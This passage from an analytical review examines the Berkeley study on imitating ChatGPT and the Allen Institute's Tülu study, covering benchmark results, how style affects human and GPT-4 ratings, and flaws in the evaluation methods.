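Part of this difference could come from ties. If GPT-4 always picked a winner and the crowdworkers called a tie on 40% of the prompts, their rates could differ by 20 points even if their views of the models were the same. The order of the answers could also matter, because GPT-4 tends to prefer the first one. The group randomised the order for its human raters but did not report whether it did so for GPT-4.

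The matching trends are more informative than the difference in level, since a fixed habit in handling ties or order would affect every model similarly. The matching trends also make it less likely that tired or careless workers caused the plateau. Gudibande and colleagues thought the agreement might mean that GPT-4 could be a cheap replacement for human raters on some tasks, or that it shared some of their biases. For difficult subjects, they recommended expert raters and harder prompts instead.

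## The Berkeley study: tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics

Crowdworkers had judged the largest imitation model as good as ChatGPT or better on about 70% of prompts. To find out whether the models had also gained knowledge and skill, Gudibande and colleagues gave them tests with checkable answers. On most tests, scores stayed flat or fell as the models trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations.

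### Scores by amount of data and size of base model

The prompts contained five solved examples for MMLU, three for Natural Questions and six for GSM8K, whose examples also showed the working. The HumanEval prompts contained no examples. Broad imitation did not raise LLaMA-13B above its untuned score on any of the four tests, even with 150 million tokens of data, and on some tests more data lowered its score.

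The model had plenty of room to improve, since the untuned LLaMA-13B had scored 15.8% on HumanEval and 17.8% on GSM8K in tests by Touvron and colleagues. The training data also included programming, as about a sixth of the hand-sorted ShareGPT queries concerned code.

Larger base models, by contrast, did steadily better after the same imitation training. The LLaMA models already differed in this way before anyone fine-tuned them, as the scores that Touvron and colleagues reported for the untuned models show:

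| Untuned model | Natural Questions, five examples | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 22.0% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.1% | 15.8% | 17.8% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.9% | 21.7% | 35.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 35.0% | 23.7% | 50.9% |

The Berkeley group's trend has only three points, and the lowest is GPT-2, which comes from a different family. Meta's figures make the trend more credible because they keep rising up to 65 billion parameters. However, Meta's models differ in training data as well as size, as the two largest were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the others on 1.0 trillion.

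### Natural Questions and the 6,000 synthetic pairs

Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate the 6,000 question-answer pairs for targeted imitation from ten examples in the Natural Questions validation set, such as a question about the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu). For each request, they drew five of the ten at random and asked ChatGPT for more questions about "Wikipedia-like entities" with answers of just a few words. They then discarded duplicates.

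Broad and targeted imitation had opposite effects on the scores. The last two columns give the share of the gap closed, which is negative when the model falls further behind ChatGPT:

| Base model | Untuned | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation | ChatGPT | Gap closed, broad | Gap closed, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17% | 10% | 22% | 31% | −50% | 36% |
| LLaMA-13B | 20% | 15% | 27% | 31% | −45% | 64% |

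ChatGPT scored 31 and the 13B model scored 20, a gap of 11 points. Broad imitation lowered the model's score by 5 points, widening the gap by 45%. Targeted imitation raised the score by 7 points, closing 64% of the gap. These percentages are rough because the group rounded its scores to whole numbers, so the second could be anywhere from 55% to 73%.

The smaller model with targeted training (22%) also beat the larger model, both untuned (20%) and after broad imitation (15%). On this test, the choice of training data mattered more than nearly doubling the size of the base model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one specific behaviour of ChatGPT is far more feasible than matching it broadly.

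It is less clear what the targeted models had learned. Six thousand trivia questions can cover only a small part of what people ask Google. Some of the synthetic questions may have matched test questions, since ChatGPT could have seen the public dataset, and the group described no check for this. But the models also learned from the training pairs to reply in a few words, which helps with every question on the test.

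### Lost knowledge or longer answers?

Natural Questions requires an exact match, so a model's lower score after broad imitation may come from the chattier answers it learned to give. Targeted imitation could likewise raise the score without adding knowledge.

The effect of format can be very large. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked text-davinci-003's answers to 301 of these questions by hand:

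| Prompt | Exact match | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |

Adding examples raised the exact-match score by 21 points but true accuracy by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from the format of the answers. The Berkeley differences of 5 and 7 points are small by comparison.

Matching against reference answers can rank models in the wrong order. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), ChatGPT scored higher than GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions by automatic matching (57.9% to 50.7%), but human checkers accepted more of GPT-3.5's answers (70.3% to 63.0%).

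To keep answers short, Gudibande and colleagues used a prompt that described the model as a "brief and concise question answering service" and told it to use one or two words at most. An imitation model that follows instructions well should have complied. However, the group reported only exact-match scores, so readers cannot tell how often the models gave a correct answer in too many words.

The baseline is also somewhat uncertain, because the group described a prompt with three examples but the caption of its results table calls the test zero-shot, meaning without examples. The untuned models' scores of 17% and 20% agree with the 16.8% and 20.1% that Touvron and colleagues had obtained without examples. With five examples in the prompt and no further training, Meta's models reached 22.0% and 28.1%, about the same as the 22% and 27% that the Berkeley models reached after targeted imitation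 (fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs). The prompts were not identical, but the simplest explanation is that the fine-tuning mostly taught the models to give short answers. The 64% is therefore poor evidence that imitation had transferred ChatGPT's knowledge.

If the untuned models really had no examples while the imitation models had three, the table also understates the drop in scores after broad imitation. Meta measured 23.4% for the untuned 13B model with one example and 28.1% with five, so with three it would probably have scored somewhere in between. The drop to 15% would then be at least 8 points instead of 5, although format could still be the cause.

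MMLU is a much better guide here because its scoring depends only on the answer letter. Broad imitation did not improve MMLU scores either, which is the study's strongest evidence that it added little knowledge. HumanEval is more vulnerable to the format problem because a misplaced sentence of explanation can stop a program from running.

Gudibande and colleagues attributed the drops in scores to a distribution shift, meaning that the fine-tuning conversations differed too much from the text of the tests. They left open whether limiting how far fine-tuning changes the model, or adding text like its original training data to the fine-tuning data, could prevent the drops.

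Fine-tuning can also damage a model's recall of facts. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five later LLaMA models on short factual questions and tested them with the same prompt templates, so a change of format cannot explain their results. Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples and was up to 14 points lower at 1,920. After training on 1,920 facts that the base model already knew well, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 93% of the test questions on other facts it had known well, compared with 83% after training on facts that the base model had never got right. Part of the Berkeley fall may therefore have been a real loss of recall, because ChatGPT's conversations surely contained many facts that LLaMA did not know.

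### News summaries, where broad imitation helped

The 2024 version added a test on which broad imitation clearly raised the scores. The models summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the group compared the results with reference summaries using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. In its usual form the score is

2 × (number of shared words) / (words in the summary + words in the reference).

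If the reference is "Rory McIlroy throws club into water" and a model writes "McIlroy hurled his club into a lake", the two share three words, "McIlroy", "club" and "into", so the ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 3 / (7 + 6), or 46%. The model gets no credit for "hurled" or "lake", though both are right. "Rory McIlroy throws water into club" would score 100%, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words and would give that sentence 40%. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts.

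For the targeted models, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT summarise 200,000 passages from a dataset of Reddit posts. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Base model | Untuned | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 22.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 |

Broad imitation closed about 27% of the gap for the 13B model and 37% for the 7B model. The group called this a slight improvement, but it was enough to lift the 7B model above the untuned 13B model. These gains also conflict with a claim the group kept from the first version, that broad imitation brought no improvement on any benchmark.

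The group's general explanation, that imitation helps on tasks well represented in the training data, does not fit this result very well. Only 4% of the hand-sorted ShareGPT queries were requests for a summary, while 16% concerned code, yet summaries improved and programming did not. A likelier reason is that the article being summarized already supplies the facts, so the model mainly has to do what the user asked in a suitable form, which is what models learn best from imitation.

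The size of the gain depends on the measure. Broad imitation closed only 5% of the gap for the 13B model by ROUGE-2, and 17% by ROUGE-L. ROUGE measures shared wording, which is an uncertain guide to quality. *L-Eval* (2023), a study of models that read long documents, found that ROUGE scores generally did not correlate with human ratings.

### Less toxic answers

Imitation also made the models less toxic. Gudibande and colleagues gave them RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tests how readily a model produces abusive text, and scored the responses with an automatic classifier. The 13B model's average non-toxicity score rose as it trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. The rise was modest, since the axis of their graph runs only from 0.84 to 0.92.

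The group attributed the improved toxicity scores to the imitation models having learned ChatGPT's habit of declining questionable requests. It counted this habit as part of ChatGPT's "style", but the habit also benefits users. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT carefully to decline such requests, and the imitators reproduced some of that behavior without paying people to write examples. A toxicity score does not measure whether a model has also started to refuse harmless requests.

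### Fine-tuning as a way to draw out knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues explained their results by arguing that fine-tuning mainly draws out what the base model has already learned. OpenAI had explained InstructGPT's results in much the same way. Copying ChatGPT's answers can help a model use its knowledge, but it leaves that knowledge largely unchanged.

On this view, imitating a better model may even be harmful. Suppose ChatGPT gives the birth year of a minor composer whom LLaMA has barely encountered. Training rewards LLaMA for producing that year, which can teach it to state a year whenever a user asks for one, even if it doesn't know the right one. In *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Gao (2021) traced this problem to demonstrators who know more than the model that copies them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's John Schulman similarly warned that fine-tuning on ChatGPT's data could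 make open models produce more incorrect content.

Exact-match scores cannot reveal this harm because a wrong guess and "I don't know" receive the same score. The targeted models could have become more likely to guess even as their scores rose.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the warning directly in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned a small model on answers to the same prompts, varying how many of the factual claims in those answers the base model already knew, and then asked each resulting model for 500 short biographies. The evidence supported 52% of the statements in the biographies when the base model had known all the claims, compared with 39% when it had known none. Part of the improvement came from refusals, as the first model declined 214 of the 500 requests and the second only 4. The experiment still supports the Berkeley group's advice, since the claims in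 the training answers changed how readily the model made things up.

The broader claim, that fine-tuning adds little ability of any kind, is more disputed. Zhou and colleagues had proposed much the same idea, which became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, in the LIMA paper. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant perspective. But according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the hypothesis lacked precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities", and critics have found many tasks on which models need a lot of fine-tuning to perform their best. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which a model's style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while its reasoning kept improving with more.

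The Berkeley results are compatible with both sides. Training LLaMA on a broad mixture of chats did not make it better at mathematics, but the group never tried targeted imitation on GSM8K or HumanEval, so the evidence is stronger for facts than for skills.

### The advice to build better base models

In April, Geng and colleagues had suggested that better data might improve open models more than greater size would. In May, nearly the same people wrote that the "highest leverage action" was to build better base models. They also argued that a company with a much stronger base model has an advantage that imitators cannot easily remove, while one that fine-tunes a freely available model on private data is easier to copy.

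The new experiments only partly support this change of mind. The group varied the amount of broad data and the model's size, but its April suggestion was about data quality. Its closest test of quality was targeted imitation, in which the smaller model overtook the larger one, possibly just by learning the answer format. "Leverage" also suggests a return on effort, and the group did not compare how much effort each approach takes. Training a base model like LLaMA-13B takes hundreds of times as much computing as fine-tuning it. A university group could afford only the fine-tuning, even if a better base model would help far more.

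Gudibande and colleagues named several other reasons for caution. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during training, which would inflate its scores and make the gap look too large, but would not explain why imitation failed to improve on the base model. The group had also collected its data with simple methods, and thought that choosing the queries more cleverly might work better. It had trained models only to copy ChatGPT's answers. Another option is to train a model on ChatGPT's judgements of the model's own answers.

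The abstract of the 2024 version is milder than the original. In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that "model imitation is a false promise". In the later abstract, they acknowledge that imitation is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, but conclude that it falls short of its full promise in many ways. They also changed "highest" to "higher" where they describe building better base models as the highest leverage action, although a heading inside the paper keeps the old wording. A closing question about whether open developers should continue "stealing" from OpenAI now refers to imitating company products.

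The original abstract said that "an unwieldy amount of imitation data" could close the gap between open models and ChatGPT, but the later one says that more imitation data alone cannot. The experiments used at most 150 million tokens, so they do not rule out that far more data would work. The body of the 2024 paper makes the weaker claim that matching ChatGPT by imitation alone may require extremely large and much more varied datasets.

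## Whether style explains the high ratings

Gudibande and colleagues argued that the models got high ratings despite flat test scores because they copied ChatGPT's style. They measured how closely the models copied that style, but only inferred that it raised their ratings.

### How closely the models copied ChatGPT

The group compared ChatGPT's answers with those of the untuned LLaMA and of imitation models trained on 20, 80 and 150 million tokens. Because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the group also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the original, as a rough ceiling:

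| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Words in common with ChatGPT's answer (score) | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
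| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The figures for lists and summary paragraphs cover only the prompts where ChatGPT's answer included one. The word score reflects how many individual words two answers share, regardless of order. A length correlation of 1 would mean that the length of a model's answers rose and fell exactly in step with ChatGPT's, and 0 would mean the lengths were unrelated. GPT-4 judged whether each answer had an authoritative tone.

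The models clearly picked up ChatGPT's style much faster than its knowledge. With 150 million tokens of imitation data, the model closed 97% of the gap between LLaMA and the ceiling for lists, 94% for length and 77% for shared words. The same kind of training closed none of the gap with ChatGPT on MMLU.

Some of the measures are less strict than they seem. The group did not report how often the models wrote a list when ChatGPT had not, so a model that put a list in every answer would score 100% for lists. A model whose answers were all half as long as ChatGPT's could still have a perfect length correlation. Shared words partly reflect content, since two correct answers to a factual question will both contain the fact.

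The untuned LLaMA scored low partly because it often failed to follow instructions, so some of the rise from 13% to 50% came from the tuned model learning to follow them.

The timing partly fits the style explanation, because tone had reached its ceiling by 20 million tokens and the ratings also levelled off early. But the use of lists kept rising, from 50% to 81%, without a matching rise in the ratings, so lists probably did not matter much to the raters. A plateau would also be expected if the raters had judged only content, because the models' knowledge did not improve with more data either. The ratings and the style measures both rose most between the untuned model and the lightly trained one, but the models also learned to follow instructions at that stage.

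### A wrong answer in the right form

Gudibande and colleagues illustrated the problem by printing two answers to the question "How does actor critic improve over REINFORCE?" Actor critic and REINFORCE are methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

REINFORCE lets the program play a whole game and then makes each move it played more likely in proportion to the final score. Suppose the program usually scores 10 points from a certain position. One move there leads to a score of 12 and another to 8. REINFORCE makes both moves more likely because both scores are positive, and the better move pulls ahead only over many games. Learning is slow because luck in the rest of the game affects the credit each move gets.

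An actor-critic method adds a second learned component. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how many points to expect from each position. The program then adjusts a move's probability according to

advantage = points actually obtained − points the critic expected.

With an expected score of 10, the two moves get +2 and −2, so the program immediately learns to prefer one and avoid the other. The critic can also estimate the rest of the score after each move, so the program doesn't have to wait for the end of the game. The critic therefore makes learning less noisy and usually faster.

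ChatGPT's answer included this point. The imitation model's answer began with a correct sentence, that actor-critic methods combine an actor with a critic, and then listed four differences, all of them wrong:

- It claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. REINFORCE has no critic.
- It claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate actor for each action. REINFORCE has one policy, or rule for choosing actions, that covers them all.
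- It claimed that REINFORCE learns "the policy and actor separately". The actor is the policy.
- It claimed that actor-critic methods rely on an "optimistic" estimate of value while REINFORCE uses the critic's. Optimism is not what sets actor-critic methods apart, and REINFORCE still has no critic.

Both answers use the field's vocabulary, and both open with an overview, continue with a numbered list and close with a paragraph that begins "Overall". A rater who had never heard of REINFORCE would have to read about the method to learn that the claim that it has critics is wrong. A careful layperson might have caught one mistake, because the imitation model's first sentence equates the actor with the policy but its third point treats them as different.

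The example shows that an imitation model can give a badly wrong answer in ChatGPT's style, but the researchers picked it themselves, so it is not evidence of how often this happened. They also did not report whether the crowdworkers rated this pair of answers or, if so, which one they preferred.

### The untested step

Style can explain the 70% rating only if the imitation model's answers to the 255 prompts contained more errors than ChatGPT's and the raters overlooked or excused those errors because of how the answers were written. Gudibande and colleagues tested neither condition, since they did not fact-check the rated answers or show raters the same content in different styles. Their evidence of weak factual knowledge came from separate tests with different questions.

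GPT-4 found an authoritative tone in 98% of answers from each of ChatGPT and the most heavily trained imitation model, so tone gave raters no reason to prefer the imitation model. At most, it could have kept them from rating that model lower. In that case, there would probably be many ties and near-random choices between the two models, and few clear wins for the imitation model. The combined rate of wins and ties cannot confirm this because it does not separate the two.

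### Easy prompts and deserved credit

The raters may also have judged most of the answers correctly. A model needs little knowledge to write a play about a porcupine, and if both models did that well, a tie was the right rating. In the group's hand count, general questions made up only 16% of ShareGPT queries. That share rises to about a quarter without programming, non-English and invalid queries, which the group mostly kept out of the test.

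If the test prompts had a similar mix, the raters could have caught many factual failures without this being visible in the overall figure. Suppose the imitation model tied with or beat ChatGPT on only half of the general questions. It would then need a rate of about 76% on the remaining prompts to reach 70% overall:

0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 76% ≈ 70%.

The hand count covered only 50 queries, so the proportions are rough, but they show how little a single average reveals about knowledge.

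Leaving out programming prompts had a similar effect. If they had made up 16% of the test and ChatGPT had won every one, a rate of 70% on the other prompts would have dropped to 59% overall.

Raters may also have given the models credit for following instructions. Gudibande and colleagues accepted that imitation improved this ability, and listed it in their conclusion alongside style and "persona". This improvement easily explains why people preferred the imitation models to the untuned LLaMA. It also explains much of why the models rated close to ChatGPT on prompts that mainly require doing what the user asked.

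The larger imitation models could have received higher ratings because their content was better or because they copied ChatGPT's style more faithfully. If the smaller models, built on GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, copied that style just as well, then style alone was not enough to produce high ratings. The group did not report style measures for these models, only for different amounts of training data.

### Whether a confident tone hides errors

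The best support for the style explanation comes from an experiment on other models. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five chat models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious, as if they did not know the topic, or assertive and very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. After they had excluded refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

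| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They marked errors about half as often as the researchers did when the tone was cautious, and about a tenth as often when it was assertive. They reported so few even though their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The Berkeley workers only had to say which answer was better overall, so they probably checked less.

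This experiment doesn't fully test the Berkeley claim, because the hidden instructions changed the answers' content as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' percentages also fit samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per row, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. But the gap between crowdworkers and researchers on the assertive answers is much too large to be chance, and it's good evidence that crowdworkers miss most factual errors in confident prose.

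Hosking and colleagues also found that raters may give little weight to the errors they notice. A separate group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. An imitation model that always attempts an answer would score well with such raters even when it gets things wrong.

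General impressions also affected judgements of accuracy. Crowdworkers rated an answer as less factual when the researchers paired it with the wrong prompt, although its statements were no less true. A model that follows instructions well may therefore seem more accurate than it is, even without a confident tone. This makes it hard to separate the effect of style from the credit raters gave for following instructions.

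For a related experiment in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers. Crowdworkers rated long answers with several major factual errors above short correct ones (1025 to 970 on the Elo scale used in chess).

### Votes on newer chat models

More recent studies cover far more votes, but most measure which features are associated with winning, not which ones cause it. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) lists the traits that votes in Chatbot Arena favoured most. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Voters tended to favour correct answers, but their choices were more strongly associated with formatting and length.

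*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 1,396 crowdworkers gave to 21 models in late 2023. Length correlated most strongly with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale. People also considered longer answers more "factual and informative", but the density of names and numbers made almost no difference to that judgement. However, the researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate, and longer answers may well be more informative.

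*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of chat models that search the web, came closer to separating appearance from substance. It used a language model to check whether the cited web pages supported the claims in 800 conversations. Supporting citations were associated with winning votes (coefficient 0.285), but irrelevant citations were associated almost as strongly (0.273). Voters apparently liked to see sources and seldom opened them. An irrelevant citation does not make a claim false, however, so this is evidence that voters reward signs of credibility without checking them, not that they reward wrong answers. Length also mattered less than half as much for factual lookups as for all prompts together, which suggests that long answers impress people less when they want a specific fact.

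Style can also be a fair clue to quality. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,000 votes from a French government site where visitors compare anonymous models. Answers with more bold text won more often. But correcting the ranking for formatting did not make it agree better with tests of ability, as would be expected if bold text and lists merely fooled voters. Across 38 models, the ranking's correlation with a broad index of benchmark results was 0.72 before the correction and 0.70 after it, too small a change to mean much. One possible reason is that stronger models also organise their answers better, so the correction removes some credit they deserve.

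If well-organised, confident answers usually come from capable models, a rater who cannot check the facts is sensible to rely on style. Imitation training weakens this link between style and capability. When a model has learned ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge, relying on style is a mistake. This makes the Berkeley explanation more plausible for imitation models than for chat models in general.

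### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The crowdworkers probably missed errors, partly because the answers sounded confident. But the evidence does not show that style produced most of the 70%, because easy prompts and real skill at following instructions could have produced a similar figure. Gudibande and colleagues titled this part of their argument "Imitation models learn style, not content". That title fits their style measurements and test results fairly well, but it is stronger than their evidence about the raters.

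Several checks would give different results under the two accounts:

| Check | If style hid the errors | If the answers mostly deserved their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check both answers to all 255 prompts | The imitation model makes many more errors | The two models make similar numbers of errors |
| Look at the prompts where only the imitation model made a serious error | Its rate stays near 70% | Its rate is far lower |
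| Rewrite its answers in a plain style with the same content | Its rate falls | Its rate hardly changes |
| Give the same raters harder factual questions | Its rate stays high | Its rate falls |

Rewriting the answers is the most direct way to test whether style causes the high ratings. In 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues still listed such an experiment as a next step, and concluded that without it they could not separate bias from quality in their own votes.

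Fact-checking would cost less, since it needs no new raters. Using the 510 answers and the ratings that Gudibande and colleagues had promised to release, a checker who spent ten minutes on each answer would need about 85 hours. If only the imitation model had made a serious error on 60 of the prompts, the standard error of its rate on those prompts would be about 6 points, small enough to distinguish 70% from 40%. A high rate could still mean that raters had noticed the errors and didn't mind, so a new round of ratings should also ask raters to mark any mistakes.

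## The Allen Institute study: expert raters and a wider set of tests

In June 2023, within weeks of the Berkeley study, Wang, Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington asked a better-educated group of raters to judge whether answers were right, which the Berkeley workers never had to do. For *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), they also trained dozens of open models and gave them a wider set of tests. The scores below come from the paper's October revision unless stated otherwise.

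### Twelve datasets and a mixture

The group fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on twelve instruction datasets. Some contained model-generated answers, such as Alpaca's examples and ShareGPT conversations, while others came from people. The human-derived Flan V2 consists of existing language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions, and its answers average only 31 tokens.

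The group also made two training mixtures. The human mixture combined Flan V2, worked solutions to reasoning problems, and two sets of answers that people had written from scratch. The larger mixture added ShareGPT, programming examples from text-davinci-003 (Code-Alpaca), and Alpaca's prompts with new answers from GPT-4 (GPT4-Alpaca). Models trained on the larger mixture are called Tülu. They are only partly imitation models, so their scores alone do not isolate the effect of imitation.

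Besides MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the tests included BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult reasoning tasks) and TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages). For 805 instructions, GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003.

### What the educated raters saw

The 18 human raters were Ai2 researchers or University of Washington students, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. They judged answers to 332 prompts, 252 from the self-instruct test set and 80 from the Vicuna evaluation. For each prompt they saw two unnamed answers in random order and made two kinds of judgement:

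1. They marked each answer as acceptable or not. An acceptable answer had to do what the user asked, contain no significant errors and not repeat itself.
2. They said which answer was more helpful, choosing between "clearly better" or "slightly better" for either side and a tie.

The group encouraged the raters to use Google or other tools. Most of the prompts came from the set that LMSYS had criticised for being too easy to show differences between good chatbots, so any gap that appeared was probably not due to unusually hard questions.

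The raters compared the 65B Tülu with ChatGPT, the 7B Tülu and a 65B model trained on the human mixture. ChatGPT had the highest acceptance rate, followed by the 65B Tülu, the 65B human-mixture model and the 7B Tülu. In pairwise comparisons, the raters also preferred ChatGPT to the 65B Tülu, by a margin that Wang and colleagues called "nontrivial".

Educated raters saw a gap between ChatGPT and an open model five times the size of Berkeley's largest. This suggests that they were harder to impress than the crowdworkers, but the two groups didn't rate the same answers, and the prompts, models and rating questions all differed. The crowdworkers may also have seen a gap, because the equal-or-better rate includes ties and could have hidden it.

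Despite their education, the raters did not agree especially often. Two people judged each of about 120 comparisons, and they agreed on acceptability 84% of the time. If each had accepted 80% of answers at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time. Their agreement score on preference was 72%, compared with 82% for Zhou's crowdworkers and 56% for random clicking under the same scoring scheme. The expert raters' pairs of answers may have been harder to tell apart, but the result gives no reason to treat a single expert's preference as definitive.

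The acceptability question was probably the more valuable change. GPT-4 preferred the 7B Tülu's answers to text-davinci-003's on 48.6% of the instructions, and the 65B human-mixture model's on 43.4%. Human raters, however, found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often than the 7B model's. The tests also favored the 65B model, which scored 60.4% on MMLU and 60.0% on GSM8K, compared with 44.8% and 25.0% for the 7B Tülu. The raters never compared these two models with each other, so it is unclear whether people would also have preferred the weaker one if asked only which answer was better.

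The paper's abstract goes further than this evidence, stating that both human and model preferences failed to reflect differences in ability that the benchmarks exposed. Yet the body reports that the human results largely agreed with the benchmarks. The human raters also judged none of the models for which GPT-4's preferences and the test scores differed most. The study therefore provides evidence mainly against GPT-4's preference ratings.

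Ai2 released its human annotations, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Tulu Human Evaluation* lists the acceptability judgements item by item.

### High preference, modest test scores

GPT-4's preferences and the test scores came apart clearly among the 13B models, which all started from the same base model:

| Training data | MMLU, no examples | Average of five tests | Preferred to text-davinci-003 by GPT-4 |
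|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 42.3% | 33.6 | not tested |
| ShareGPT | 49.3% | 36.3 | 70.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9% | 32.5 | 63.1% |
| Larger mixture (Tülu) | 49.3% | 42.9 | 56.5% |
| Human mixture | 50.2% | 40.1 | 35.0% |
| Alpaca | 45.0% | 30.4 | 21.9% |
| Flan V2 | 50.6% | 35.1 | 3.2% |

Wang and colleagues reported averages of 42.0 for ShareGPT and 45.2 for Tülu, but those averages include GPT-4's preference as a sixth score. Without it, Tülu's lead grows from 3.2 to 6.6 points.

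Flan V2 produced the best MMLU score and the worst preference rate. The low rate may be fair, because a model that has learned to answer in a few words will do well on exam questions but badly when someone asks for a letter. Preference ratings and knowledge tests measure different things, so neither can substitute for the other.

The two Alpaca rows use the same prompts, so they show the effect of the answers especially well. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's nearly tripled the preference rate, from 21.9% to 63.1%, but raised the five-test average by only 2 points. GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 162 tokens against 65. The judge may also have been biased toward answers resembling its own.

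Model size made little difference to some of these ratings. In GPT-4's evaluations, a 7B model trained on ShareGPT had a preference rate of 62.4%, compared with 61.8% for the 65B Tülu. Yet the 7B model solved only 9.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the 65B model solved 59.0%. GPT-4's preferences would not have helped anyone choose the model that was better at mathematics.

### GPT-4's liking for long, varied answers

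Across the 13B models, the preference rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. This count reflects both length and variety, because repeating a sentence adds no unique tokens.

To see how well this measure alone could reproduce GPT-4's ratings, Wang and colleagues built a dummy judge that always chose the answer with more unique tokens, whether or not it was true. The win rates it gave models were generally higher than GPT-4's, but a linear fit to them accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's win rates across models.

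The datasets with short answers mostly came from academic tasks, while those with long answers came from conversations. Models that learned to write longer answers therefore also tended to learn to behave like assistants, so the correlation does not show that GPT-4 judged answers by length alone. The correlation also compares averages for whole models, and a test of GPT-4's bias would have to vary the length of individual answers while keeping their content fixed.

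Still, the ranking is weak evidence of ability, because a judge that rewards padding would produce much the same ranking as one that rewards useful detail. The problem became so well known that the developers of AlpacaEval, the tool behind these comparisons, added an official disclaimer about length. According to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, many in the field considered a model stronger if it achieved the same win rate with shorter answers.

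### Did ShareGPT training raise test scores?

The Berkeley group had found no benchmark gains from broad imitation in its first version, yet in the Ai2 study ShareGPT training raised LLaMA-13B's score on MMLU by 7 points and on GSM8K by 12.5. Much of the conflict disappears when one looks at how each test was run:

| Test of the 13B model | Untuned | After ShareGPT training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
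| MMLU, no examples | 42.3 | 49.3 | +7.0 |
| MMLU, five examples | 46.4 | 47.7 | +1.3 |
| GSM8K, with written working | 14.5 | 27.0 | +12.5 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, with written working | 39.3 | 40.4 | +1.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | 37.1 | 23.1 | −14.0 |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 16.2 | 16.1 | −0.1 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 28.6 | 34.1 | +5.5 |
| TyDiQA, passage supplied | 43.2 | 30.5 | −12.7 |
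| TyDiQA, from memory | 11.5 | 7.1 | −4.4 |

Berkeley's MMLU test included five examples in the prompt. With five examples, the gain in the Ai2 study was only 1.3 points, or 6% of the gap to ChatGPT. The 7-point gain appeared when the prompt had no examples, most likely because fine-tuning had taught the model to handle questions without them. Adding examples to the prompt gives the untuned model much of the same help.

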